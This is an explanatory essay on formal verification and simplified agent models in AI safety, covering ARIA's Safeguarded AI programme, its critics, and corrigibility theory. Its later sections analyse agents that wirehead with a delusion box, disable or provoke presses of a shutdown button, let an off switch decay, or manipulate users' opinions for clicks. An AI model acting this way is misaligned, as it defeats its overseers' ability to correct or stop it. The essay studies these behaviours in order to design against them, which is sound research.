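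Their own verifier checks a system for structural faults before it runs, using twelve rules based partly on good practice in simulation. They tested it on 48 workflows with known design flaws and on 168 rearranged variants, and report that it reliably detected violations even when the rearrangement obscured them. The test was fairly favorable to the verifier, because they had made the workflows by altering three working designs. The rules help catch common errors, but a workflow can satisfy all twelve and still do harm.

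### Proofs that depend on a model of the world

A four-state table is enough for a robot with one button. A gate for an AI system that runs a power grid would need a model of the grid, and perhaps of the people who depend on it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues put a model of this kind at the centre of the design. The design has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it.
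- A safety specification describes mathematically which of those effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the world model predicts.

The AI system can be a neural network that nobody is able to interpret. Nearly all of the formal description is about its environment.

Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a programme document from May 2026, sets out requirements for each component. World models would need to combine software, physics, chance, and uncertainty that can't be expressed as a probability. A specification might cap the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. A certificate should be much easier to check than to find, so that an untrusted AI can search for it and a small trusted program can check it.

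A simple example shows how a certificate can do this. Suppose an AI controls a grid that fails if its reserve of spare capacity reaches zero. In the world model, the reserve under this controller has a 2/3 chance each hour of growing by one unit and a 1/3 chance of shrinking by one unit. The specification requires the probability that the grid ever fails to be below 0.1%.

The certificate is a score for every possible size of the reserve. The score can't be negative, has to be at least 1 when the reserve is zero, and must not rise on average from one hour to the next. By a standard theorem, the score at the start is then an upper limit on the probability that the grid ever fails. A score of (1/2)ⁿ for a reserve of n units works, because the average score an hour later is

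2/3 × (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/3 × (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1/2)ⁿ

A grid that starts with ten units has a score of 1/1024, just under 0.1%, so it meets the specification. Finding a suitable score for a real grid might take an enormous search, but the checker would still only have to confirm the three conditions.

But if the reserve in fact grows and shrinks with equal probability, it will eventually reach zero, however large it starts. The certificate contains no error, but the guarantee is worthless because the world model had the wrong probabilities. Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build world models accurate enough for the dangers that matter most. Ammann's document includes monitoring during operation to catch observations that don't fit the model, which would help if the warning came early enough.

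### ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. In its founding document, *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) argued that testing would not be reliable enough for AI systems able to exploit situations beyond human experience. He expected that people would eventually be able to build models, open to human audit, of the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on. He conceded that verifying a fully general AI might be impossible, and suggested instead using such an AI to help write specifications and then to produce solutions that people could certify.

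The programme's first plan was to build a "gatekeeper". According to Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, a notice of the first call for proposals, this would be an AI system for understanding and reducing the risks of other AI agents. The guarantees would resemble those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

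That plan has since changed a lot. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said he had cancelled a competition for a team to train specialised AI for the programme because ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into a broader set of open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

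ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The agency explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it had started from the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that this had proved false. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely. A gatekeeper can restrain only the AI systems whose owners choose to use it, so the programme now puts more weight on making society's software harder to attack.

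In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its research portfolio and moved the programme into a wider area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. According to the agency's note on Dalrymple's 2023 document, the original remit continues in full and the change affected no active funding. The programme has a budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices.

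Cybersecurity is a sensible place to look for early results. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by hired testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. Such proofs have usually become much harder to write as systems grow, and AI might reduce the work. Dalrymple's example was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids and air traffic control now use. Proving a firewall correct requires a model of messages and software, which is far easier to write than a model of everything that people value.

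Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can make formal verification cheaper. It would be much weaker evidence that anyone can write a world model good enough to govern a powerful general AI. ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, and it never reported that the world models had failed. But it cancelled the round of projects that would have tested them most directly. Earlier projects on physical systems could continue to their planned end, and one has built mathematical models of drug supply chains after interviewing more than 80 people in the industry.

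Ammann says some things would remain unproved even if the tools worked. As AI systems write more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to read and judge. Someone who receives a proof from another organisation also needs evidence that it is about the system they will actually use. The checker is supposed to make blind trust in the AI unnecessary, but Ammann lists as an open question how much the approach will still depend on reliable, well-aligned AI systems.

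## The case against relying on formal agent models

Critics of formal methods in AI safety doubt that anyone can prove a general AI system will behave well, or that models of idealised agents help people build real ones. They rarely deny that a proof can make an operating-system kernel more secure.

### No program can check every agent

In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) starts from the usual model of an agent that acts, perceives, and chooses its next action based on the history. He represents a standard of behaviour as a set of histories, which he calls Good. The standard must be non-trivial, meaning that some histories are Good and others are not, and viable, meaning that the empty history is Good and an agent with a Good history can always keep it Good. An agent meets the standard if, after every Good history, it chooses an action that keeps the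 history Good.

Jilk proved that no program can correctly decide for every agent whether it meets the standard. The proof needs one agent that meets the standard and one that doesn't. Viability guarantees that the first exists, since an agent can always pick one of the available Good actions. For the second, Jilk takes any history that isn't Good, traces it back to the last point where it was still Good, and describes an agent that takes the bad step there. So some programs meet the standard and others don't, and whether a program meets it depends only on what the program does. By Rice's theorem (1953), no general procedure can decide such a property for all programs.

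No program can correctly determine, for every robot, whether it will always obey its stop button. Given any computer program M, we can build a robot that runs the first n steps of M before making its own nth move. The robot follows its designer's policy until M finishes, and then ignores the button. It satisfies G(pressed → X halted) only if M runs forever. A checker that was right about every such robot could therefore be used to determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

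Jilk's proof has a small gap. In his model the agent acts before it perceives the result, but his definition of viability lets the Good action depend on that later perception. Suppose a history is Good only if the agent has predicted every coin toss correctly. One of the two predictions always turns out to be right, so this standard counts as viable, but no agent can be sure of meeting it. A checker that outputs "no" for every agent would therefore always be correct, which contradicts the theorem. The proof works if viability instead requires an action that is Good whatever happens next and that a program can find.

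The theorem rules out a checker that works on every agent, but engineers only need a proof about one agent, and they can choose an agent that makes the proof easy. Jilk partly grants this, saying that developers can still write proofs by hand and that an agent that never acts obviously conforms. He also describes a "deontological governor", which is the same idea as the gate between the neural network and the robot's motors. He thinks it would be fairly easy to build and verify if a program can evaluate the rules, and that it wouldn't have to change as the agent learned. His theorem therefore gives developers a reason to design agents from the start so that their properties can be proved.

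He worries more about the rules themselves. If an agent can build other agents, enforcing a rule against building badly behaved ones requires telling good programs from bad, which is the same undecidable question. Developers could require every successor to carry the same governor, but then the successor would need the same inputs and outputs as the original.

Jilk also argues that a proof can be about the wrong part of an agent. Suppose developers give a robot a small component that outputs either "good" or "bad", prove that it always outputs "good", and leave everything else to unverified software. They have proved that the robot has good intentions, but they still don't know what it will do. Jilk thinks a verified decision-maker in a layered design is better but has the same weakness. A robot with the rule "never kill a human" needs an account of what counts as killing. No list of weapons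 and poisons will be complete, and a rule against causing deaths requires an account of what counts as causing one. Dennis and colleagues accept this limit on their method, and Jilk accepts that the method can be useful in a narrow, regulated domain. He mainly objects to people using words like "guarantee" about general AI.

### Dewey's search for a precedent

Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety research at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had made a grant to MIRI. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) assessed the part of MIRI's research that tries to describe reasoning and decision-making completely, from first principles. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI was unsatisfying as a description of how an AI system should reason, and that people should worry about an advanced AI if they couldn't describe how it worked in a way that made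 them confident in it.

But he had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone fix that system's problems or design one that avoided them. AIXI was 17 years old by then, and the most he could report was that two accomplished machine learning researchers found it a useful source of inspiration.

Dewey estimated that MIRI's theory, once mature, would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if people had done relatively little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance once he took other research into account. Both estimates are conditional on the theory maturing, so the chance that the research programme would help this much must be lower.

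Part of his doubt was about how well the axioms described working systems. Someone could in principle describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, but this might not help anyone see how the network fails, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the axioms attractive. He was also influenced by how few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers, and concluded from the reviews that the research had little potential to reduce risks compared with other technical work.

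The drop from 20% to 10% came from an alternative that Dewey found more promising and took largely from Paul Christiano. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. The system wouldn't have to imitate human judgment perfectly, because even a vague understanding of people would tell it that they don't want to be killed. It could also check with people when it was unsure. This approach is closer than AIXI to how developers have since trained their systems, though Dewey admitted that his arguments for it were loose.

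The reviews are weaker evidence than they look. As one commenter pointed out, all four technical advisers for the MIRI grant had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Dewey believed MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, though few philosophers had taken it up. He trusted the few who had evaluated it seriously, and said he had no comparable endorsement for the rest of MIRI's work.

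Nate Soares, replying for MIRI, said AIXI had limited influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Pearl better illustrated useful theory. He also denied that MIRI expected anyone to prove an AI's code safe before running it. MIRI worried about early design choices that look minor but prove very hard to undo. His example was the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later.

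Another commenter compared MIRI's theory to temporal logic, which programmers use to state requirements for programs that run several processes at once, because such programs are hard to get right. For example, a formula might require that any process that requests a resource eventually gets it. These formulas leave out the user interface and memory use, so they don't describe the program completely, but they still help people build it. If MIRI's theory could help in a similar way, Dewey was wrong to look only for complete descriptions. But programmers had already used temporal logic on real systems, while the commenter was guessing about what MIRI's theory might become.

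Dewey suggested using the Go program AlphaGo to test the theory MIRI was developing about uncertainty over calculations that are too long to finish. AlphaGo in effect has to estimate the results of such calculations. If the theory could explain how AlphaGo might fail, it would have the sort of application Dewey had looked for. Meanwhile, he wanted the work to continue at about its existing size, partly because few other funders were likely to support it.

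### Complicated worlds and billions of weights

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs work on symbols with fully specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of such rules. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but nobody proved that the rover would land. Dickson cites figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from roughly 50% to 40%.

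Dickson criticised the world-model proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues and an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Among other things, Tegmark and Omohundro wanted machines that synthesise DNA to come with a proof that they can't produce anything dangerous. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need data on the body's starting state. Google researchers had spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the resulting data took up 1.4 petabytes.

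In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), a developer of software-testing tools, says that the DNA proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also objects that even a small AI model has a few billion weights (the numbers it learns in training), far more than verification tools can usefully handle. A verifier could simplify the problem by treating the computer's numbers as ordinary real numbers, but the conclusions would then be about a different system. In the usual 64-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1, because the format cannot represent 10¹⁶ + 1 exactly.

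In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark responds to the point about weights by describing an automated method that extracts the algorithm a trained network has learned, writes it as Python code, and proves the code correct in Dafny, a verification language. The method worked on a network that had learned to add, and the proof covered all numbers, not just those in the training data. Tegmark called this a toy example. A model with billions of weights is far more complex, and nobody knows whether everything it has learned can be written as readable code. Other developers avoid the problem by checking a network's outputs instead of its weights.

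They then need a model of what the outputs will do. Hatfield-Dodds objects that somebody still has to show that this model matches reality. A detailed defence of the approach, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, accepts that guarantees are about models but argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. A model may correctly put the temperature below 50 degrees, for example, even if it can't predict the exact temperature. The aim is a sound overapproximation, a model that allows everything the real system might do, along with some things it never does.

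The defence applies this to viruses. A checker would pair each protein that the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and test whether any pair could let the virus into a cell, instead of simulating a body. If no pair could, the virus can't infect anyone. The checker would also reject some harmless sequences, including useful gene therapies.

How much this caution costs depends on how little the modeller knows. The power grid discussed earlier had a 1/3 chance each hour of losing a unit of its reserve, and ten units were enough to keep the probability of failure below 0.1%. Suppose the modeller knows only that the chance of losing a unit is somewhere between 1/3 and 2/5. A score of (2/3)ⁿ works for the whole range, because at 2/5 its average an hour later is

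3/5 × (2/3)ⁿ⁺¹ + 2/5 × (2/3)ⁿ⁻¹ = (2/3)ⁿ

and for smaller chances the average falls. With ten units the certificate now guarantees only that the probability of failure is at most 1.7%, and the grid needs 18 units to meet the same standard. If the range extends to 1/2, no reserve is large enough. The certificate remains sound throughout, but at some point it requires a grid that nobody can afford.

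In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic called "risible" the claim that anyone could produce useful sound overapproximations. Another asked how to produce one for human psychology, since the approach is meant to contain AI systems that might manipulate people. The defence recommends the approach for areas where the science is solid and chaos doesn't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and considers it unpromising for chatbots. The two sides still disagree about grids and viruses, but the defence concedes much of what Dickson said about misinformation.

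### Omohundro's reply about adversaries

Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers have no complete theory of physics either, but they have rules for building bridges that stand for centuries. Software could express those rules formally and prove that a new design follows them, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer.

Omohundro argued that ordinary engineering standards would not be enough. Tests give good estimates of how often a system fails if people use it much as the testers did. But an attacker looks for inputs that nobody thought to test. Such attacks used to require rare skills, but Omohundro expected AI systems to make them widely available. He concluded that only a proof covering every attack open to a given class of adversary would provide real assurance. This is a strong argument for verifying software, where the attacker has to work through a program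 whose rules are known.

Formal proof works less well for bridges. One commenter replied that a malicious designer could satisfy every current design rule and still produce a bridge that collapses, since the rules were written for designers who want the bridge to stand. An adversary can search for mistakes in the model as well as in the design. Omohundro brought up the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed when a container ship lost power and hit it. Others asked how anyone could have proved that the ship would keep its power. Engineers usually draw circuit diagrams on the assumption that the power supply works, and modeling the whole ship at the level of basic physics is infeasible. Omohundro agreed that proofs can't prevent physical failures and said that the aim was to put accurate limits on their probability.

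He also claimed that any system that is actually safe has a proof of its safety, citing Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem. But that theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that hold in every structure satisfying the axioms. The earlier robot that runs a program M becomes a counterexample if M searches for a contradiction in the prover's axioms. If those axioms are consistent, M never finishes and the robot always obeys its button. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove this robot safe. Nobody would build such a robot on purpose, and the example shows only that a safe system may lack a proof of safety unless someone designed it to have one, as Omohundro already recommends.

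### The cost of writing proofs

Jilk worried that developers would have to redo a proof every time they changed an agent's code. Chip designers can put great effort into verification because they know what a processor should do before they start, while the design of a general AI would keep changing. An engineer in the discussion of Dickson's post explained that even chip designers formally verify only small parts and rely on randomised simulation for the rest. He cited a 2023 project in which proving that a circuit divides correctly took 7.5 hours of computing, after the team had split the problem into easier pieces.

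AI has weakened this objection more than the others. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a formal proof, so developers can use its results to train a language model to write proofs. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that the success rate of such models on miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 26% to 63% in a year. Those figures date from around the start of 2025, before the progress in general-purpose models that led ARIA to change its plans.

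ARIA's current projects on production software and hardware are a better test of Jilk's worry than miniF2F, where the problems are short and people have already written the statements to be proved. If machines can prove things about large programs, developers could rerun the prover after each change, much as they now rerun tests.

Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs, but he thinks most of the difficulty is in writing the model and the specification. If a project spends half its effort on these and half on the proof, automating the proof entirely would only halve the total effort. Dickson doubts that AI at the level of human experts would speed up the modelling much, because human experts have already spent millions of hours on it. He thinks AI far beyond that level might, but by then it would be too late. Defenders of formal models expect help sooner, from AI assistants that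 suggest parts of a model and find cases where it gives surprising results, while people check everything that goes into it. Programmers already use AI in a similar way. But checking a suggested model of a power grid is harder than checking a proof, because no proof assistant can check whether the model matches the real grid.

### What the critics propose instead

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one approach among several. Much of his work has gone into Hypothesis, a testing library that around a million developers use. A programmer writes down a property that should always hold, and the library generates random inputs to try to find one that violates it. For the stop-button robot, the property could be the same formula the model checker used, and the inputs would be sequences of presses.

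A test like this runs the real program, and could run the real robot. If the motors need two steps to brake, the tester will see this on the first press, but a model checker working from the four-state table would never detect it. However, random tests often miss rare faults. There are 1,048,576 ways to press or not press a button over 20 steps. If only one of them triggers a fault, a thousand random runs have about a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

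Tests can still support a numerical claim. If 3,000 runs drawn at random from the robot's normal use all pass, a tester can be 95% confident that the robot fails in fewer than one run in a thousand. An attacker's inputs are not a random sample of normal use, so the figure doesn't apply to an attack. An engineer with enough money would want both testing and proof, because they are good at different things.

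Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making AI itself safe. He expects machine learning to remain better than hand-specified software at many tasks, and expects people to use it for them. He also doesn't think developers can avoid the problem by building tools instead of agents, because anyone can make a tool act as an agent by repeatedly asking it what a robot should do next and sending the robot the answer.

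For the dangers that remain, he would rather people spent their time on threat modelling than on a formal model of the world. They would list the dangers they fear and explain why each would or wouldn't arise. Such an argument, written down with its evidence, is close to a safety case, which operators in industries such as nuclear power use to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for the gated robot could cite the model checker's proof for the gate, brake tests for the motors, and an inspection to show that the network has no other route to the motors. A reviewer could then reject the inspection and still accept the proof.

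## What simplified models have revealed about design choices

Dewey looked for a complete description of an AI system that had helped someone fix the system, and found none. An agent model could also be useful in a more modest way, if a few lines of mathematics showed in advance that a particular goal or safeguard would go wrong once built. Researchers have claimed such results for reward-maximising agents, shutdown buttons, robots that defer to people, and recommender systems. Most of the mathematics holds up, but each result depends on assumptions that a real system may not meet.

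### AIXI and the delusion box

AIXI, Hutter's ideal reward-maximising agent, predicts its observations with Solomonoff's prior. It plans up to some horizon much as Shannon's chess program does, but at the environment's turns it averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, instead of assuming the worst case. No computer can run AIXI, but its definition is exact enough for people to work out what such an agent would do.

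In the usual model, the agent can't interfere with its own senses. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) adds a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent that the agent can program to replace any observation with another. The paper then examines which of four AIXI-like agents would use the box.

| Agent | What it maximises | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
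| Reinforcement-learning | Total reward, which arrives as part of each observation | Shows itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, as early as possible | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible worlds it can rule out | Doesn't use it consistently |

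Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reinforcement-learning agent gives probability P to the box being real. Trying the box is worth at least P per step, since a real box gives a reward of 1. Ignoring the box gives an average reward of r if the box is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so its expected value is at most Pr + (1 − P) per step. The agent will therefore use the box once P is above 1/(2 − r), if not before. If honest work earns an average of 0.5, that threshold is two-thirds.

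The goal-seeking agent may need far less confidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose honest work takes ten steps and the box can show the right observations in three. Trying the box is then worth at least P/8 and the work is worth 1/1,024, so the agent uses the box if P is above 1/128.

The knowledge-seeking agent is different because it wrote the box's program itself, so the output gives it no new information about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI. That recommendation is odd if the aim is a machine that does things for people, because this agent's only goal is to learn.

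The first three agents share the flaw of having success defined in terms of what the agent observes. The argument assumes little else beyond an agent that can alter its observations, has found out that it can, and plans well enough to take advantage. Whether trained systems pursue reward in this way is a separate question. Ring and Orseau offered arguments more often than full proofs, as Bill Hibbard pointed out in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011).

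Hibbard's remedy was to calculate utility from the agent's model of the world. A cleaning robot built this way would predict that the floor will still be dirty after it uses the box, so it would gain nothing by using it. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he acknowledges that the model has to be accurate, but adds that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler problems anyway, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Somebody still has to identify which part of the robot's learned model represents the floor, which is the difficulty Soares found with diamonds.

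Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can give itself the maximum reward forever unless something replaces its program. They argue that, in a special case with only two possible programs, the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its own code.

Setting rewards between −1 and 0 instead of between 0 and 1 can also change whether an agent tries to survive, even though adding the same number to every utility normally changes nothing. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved this for AIXI in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than one, and Martin et al. interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it dies, after which its reward is zero. An agent that receives −1 at every step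 would then do better to die at once. If the programmer adds 2 to every reward, the same agent will try to stay alive.

### Paying an agent to ignore its shutdown button

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI could respond by taking control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation, so that it has no reason to interfere.

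Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tested a version of this idea on a three-step model in which the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has a normal utility function that applies if the button isn't pressed, and a second one that rewards shutting down if it is. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutting down is worth 2, the chance of a press is one half, and disabling the button lowers utility by 1.

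- Leaving the button alone scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.
- Disabling it scores 10 − 1 = 9.

So the agent disables the button. Raising the value of shutdown by hand to prevent this can easily go too far. If shutdown were worth 20, the agent would score 15 by leaving the button alone and 20 by getting someone to press it. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might deliberately do something harmful to get people to press it.

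A correction can be calculated instead. For any first action a, let N(a) be the expected normal utility if nobody presses, S(a) the expected shutdown utility if somebody does, and p(a) the probability of a press. Add a correction f(a) to the utility after a press. The expected score is

(1 − p(a)) × N(a) + p(a) × (S(a) + f(a))

A press makes no difference to the agent if both cases are worth the same, so we need S(a) + f(a) = N(a), which gives

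f(a) = N(a) − S(a)

In the example, the correction is 10 − 2 = 8. Leaving the button alone now scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (2 + 8) = 10, while disabling it still scores 9, so the agent leaves it alone. The agent also shuts down if somebody presses the button, because the correction is the same whatever it does next and shutting down is still its best action. The correction must be recalculated whenever the agent's prospects change, since an agent that has just won a lottery expects more than 10 from carrying on.

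Substituting the correction into the score leaves only N(a). This removes the probability of a press, as intended, but it also removes S(a), the value of being able to shut down properly. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that including a function to stop the machines when someone presses the button lowers utility by 0.1. Without it, the machines keep running after a press, which has a value of −100 under the shutdown utility function.

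- With the stop function, normal operation is worth 9.9 and shutdown 2, so the correction is 7.9 and the score is 9.9.
- Without it, normal operation is worth 10 and shutdown −100, so the correction is 110 and the score is 10.

The agent leaves the function out, no matter how few resources including it would take or how much damage the runaway machines would do, because the correction fully compensates the agent for that damage. It would likewise spend no resources repairing a shutdown button that was about to fail.

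N(a) causes a second problem because it averages over only the cases where nobody presses the button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. N(a) is 5 if the agent only watches the toss. But the agent could build an arm that presses its own button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, which raises N(a) to 10, so the agent builds the arm. It acts as though shutting down after bad news prevented the bad news. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about what would happen might fix this, but they saw the agent's indifference to having a working button as harder to remove.

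This seems to me the clearest success among these results. A few lines of algebra show why a machine with the correction would let its off switch decay, even though the correction looks right at first. The algebra also shows that an agent that acts exactly like a normal maximiser until somebody presses the switch can't devote any resources to maintaining it, so designers have to decide how much the agent should devote, a question they might not have asked otherwise. Setting no limit would be a poor choice, since the agent might use up valuable resources checking the switch repeatedly.

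The result assumes that the agent maximises expected utility exactly and that its programmers can write down what a safe shutdown is. Soares and colleagues call the second assumption unrealistic. A machine that stops halfway through putting up a building could endanger people nearby, and one that first dismantles its work has to stay on for days. In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt set out conditions under which indifference works. One condition is that the agent and any agents it has built can still obey a shutdown instruction, whatever the agent did earlier, which is close to assuming that the problem is already solved.

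### A robot that is unsure what people want

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the human presses the off switch for a reason, and the robot can learn from it, whereas for the agent on the building site a press was just an event with some probability. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility without knowing exactly what that is. It can carry out an action straight away, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

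Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Switching itself off scores 0. Acting scores 6 − 3.2 = 2.8. If the robot waits for the human to decide and the human never makes a mistake, the human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting scores 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working. More generally, waiting is provably never worse than acting or switching off when the human is rational, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

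Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability q. Waiting scores

0.6 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × 8 × q = 6 − 9.2q

which falls below 2.8 when q is above about 0.35. A human who is right two times out of three is good enough. But if the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting scores 9.82 and waiting scores 9.9 − 9.98q. The robot will now bypass a human who is wrong more than 0.8% of the time. As a robot learns what people want, it has less and less reason to let them stop it.

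Sometimes this is the right behavior. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. A fixed q is also a crude model of human error, and the paper uses a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Still, it proves that a robot with no uncertainty will wait only for a human who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a robot facing a fallible human leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

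In the simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers can't solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. The paper also notes that, in its model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were another, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

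*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) challenges the deeper assumption that the programmers gave the robot correct beliefs about what the human might want. In its example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, while a risky action is worth 2 in good conditions and −50 in bad ones, which are equally likely. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which would make the robot value the bad case at +54. The robot doesn't know that this error is possible.

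In 5% of cases the error is present and conditions are bad, and the robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. These cases lower the average payoff by 2.5, and the payoff is never more than 2 in any case, so the robot does more harm than good overall. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot is certain that carrying on is better and ignores the instruction. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can do well by recommending the safe action first and then ordering a shutdown. The payoff is then 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid receiving the command, a faulty robot does so and the average is negative again.

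The off-switch theorem is correct, but it applies only when other parts of the robot already work, and people most need an off switch when those parts fail. Carey wanted a small, verified module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else, much like the gate between the neural network and the motors described earlier. He also wanted the rest of the system to have a small incentive to keep the module. The building-site agent shows that utility indifference can't supply that incentive.

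### Following the arrows

Working through the payoffs takes time, and a designer often doesn't know them. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) describe a test that needs only a diagram. A causal influence diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, its utility, and each other relevant variable, with arrows from each node to those it directly affects. The agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to that variable and then to its utility.

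Their example is a system that chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so a path runs from the decision through the opinions to the utility. The system might gain by making users more emotional if emotional people click more predictably. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the system can't change those, so no path from the decision runs through them. An earlier test, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), was less precise. Carey, Langlois and colleagues said in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) that it had overstated the incentives that shape an agent's policy.

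The diagram also suggests a redesign in which developers train a separate model to predict what the original user would have clicked on, then reward the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. But if developers train the model on people who have already read a long run of manipulative posts, the effect of those posts gets back into the reward. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on posts that people see one at a time.

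An incentive requires a path, whatever the numbers are. But a path does not guarantee an incentive, because the theorem establishes only that some set of numbers would create one, and the real numbers might not. The test also doesn't show an incentive's strength or direction. In the off-switch game, a path runs from the robot's decision, through whether the switch works, to the human's utility. This path exists both for a robot that keeps its switch and for one that disables it, so telling them apart requires calculating with the actual numbers.

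The redesigned recommender could still change people's opinions as a side effect, since posts affect opinions whether or not anyone rewards the system for it. The test is also reliable only if the arrows are correct. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers know some of them because they chose the objective themselves. The arrow from posts to opinions, however, is a claim about people and would need evidence.

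### Corrigibility theorems from 2025 and 2026

Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, shouldn't prevent presses, shouldn't cause them, should build only agents that also obey, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal. They knew of no design that met all five. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that it meets four of them, with an extension for any agents the original agent builds.

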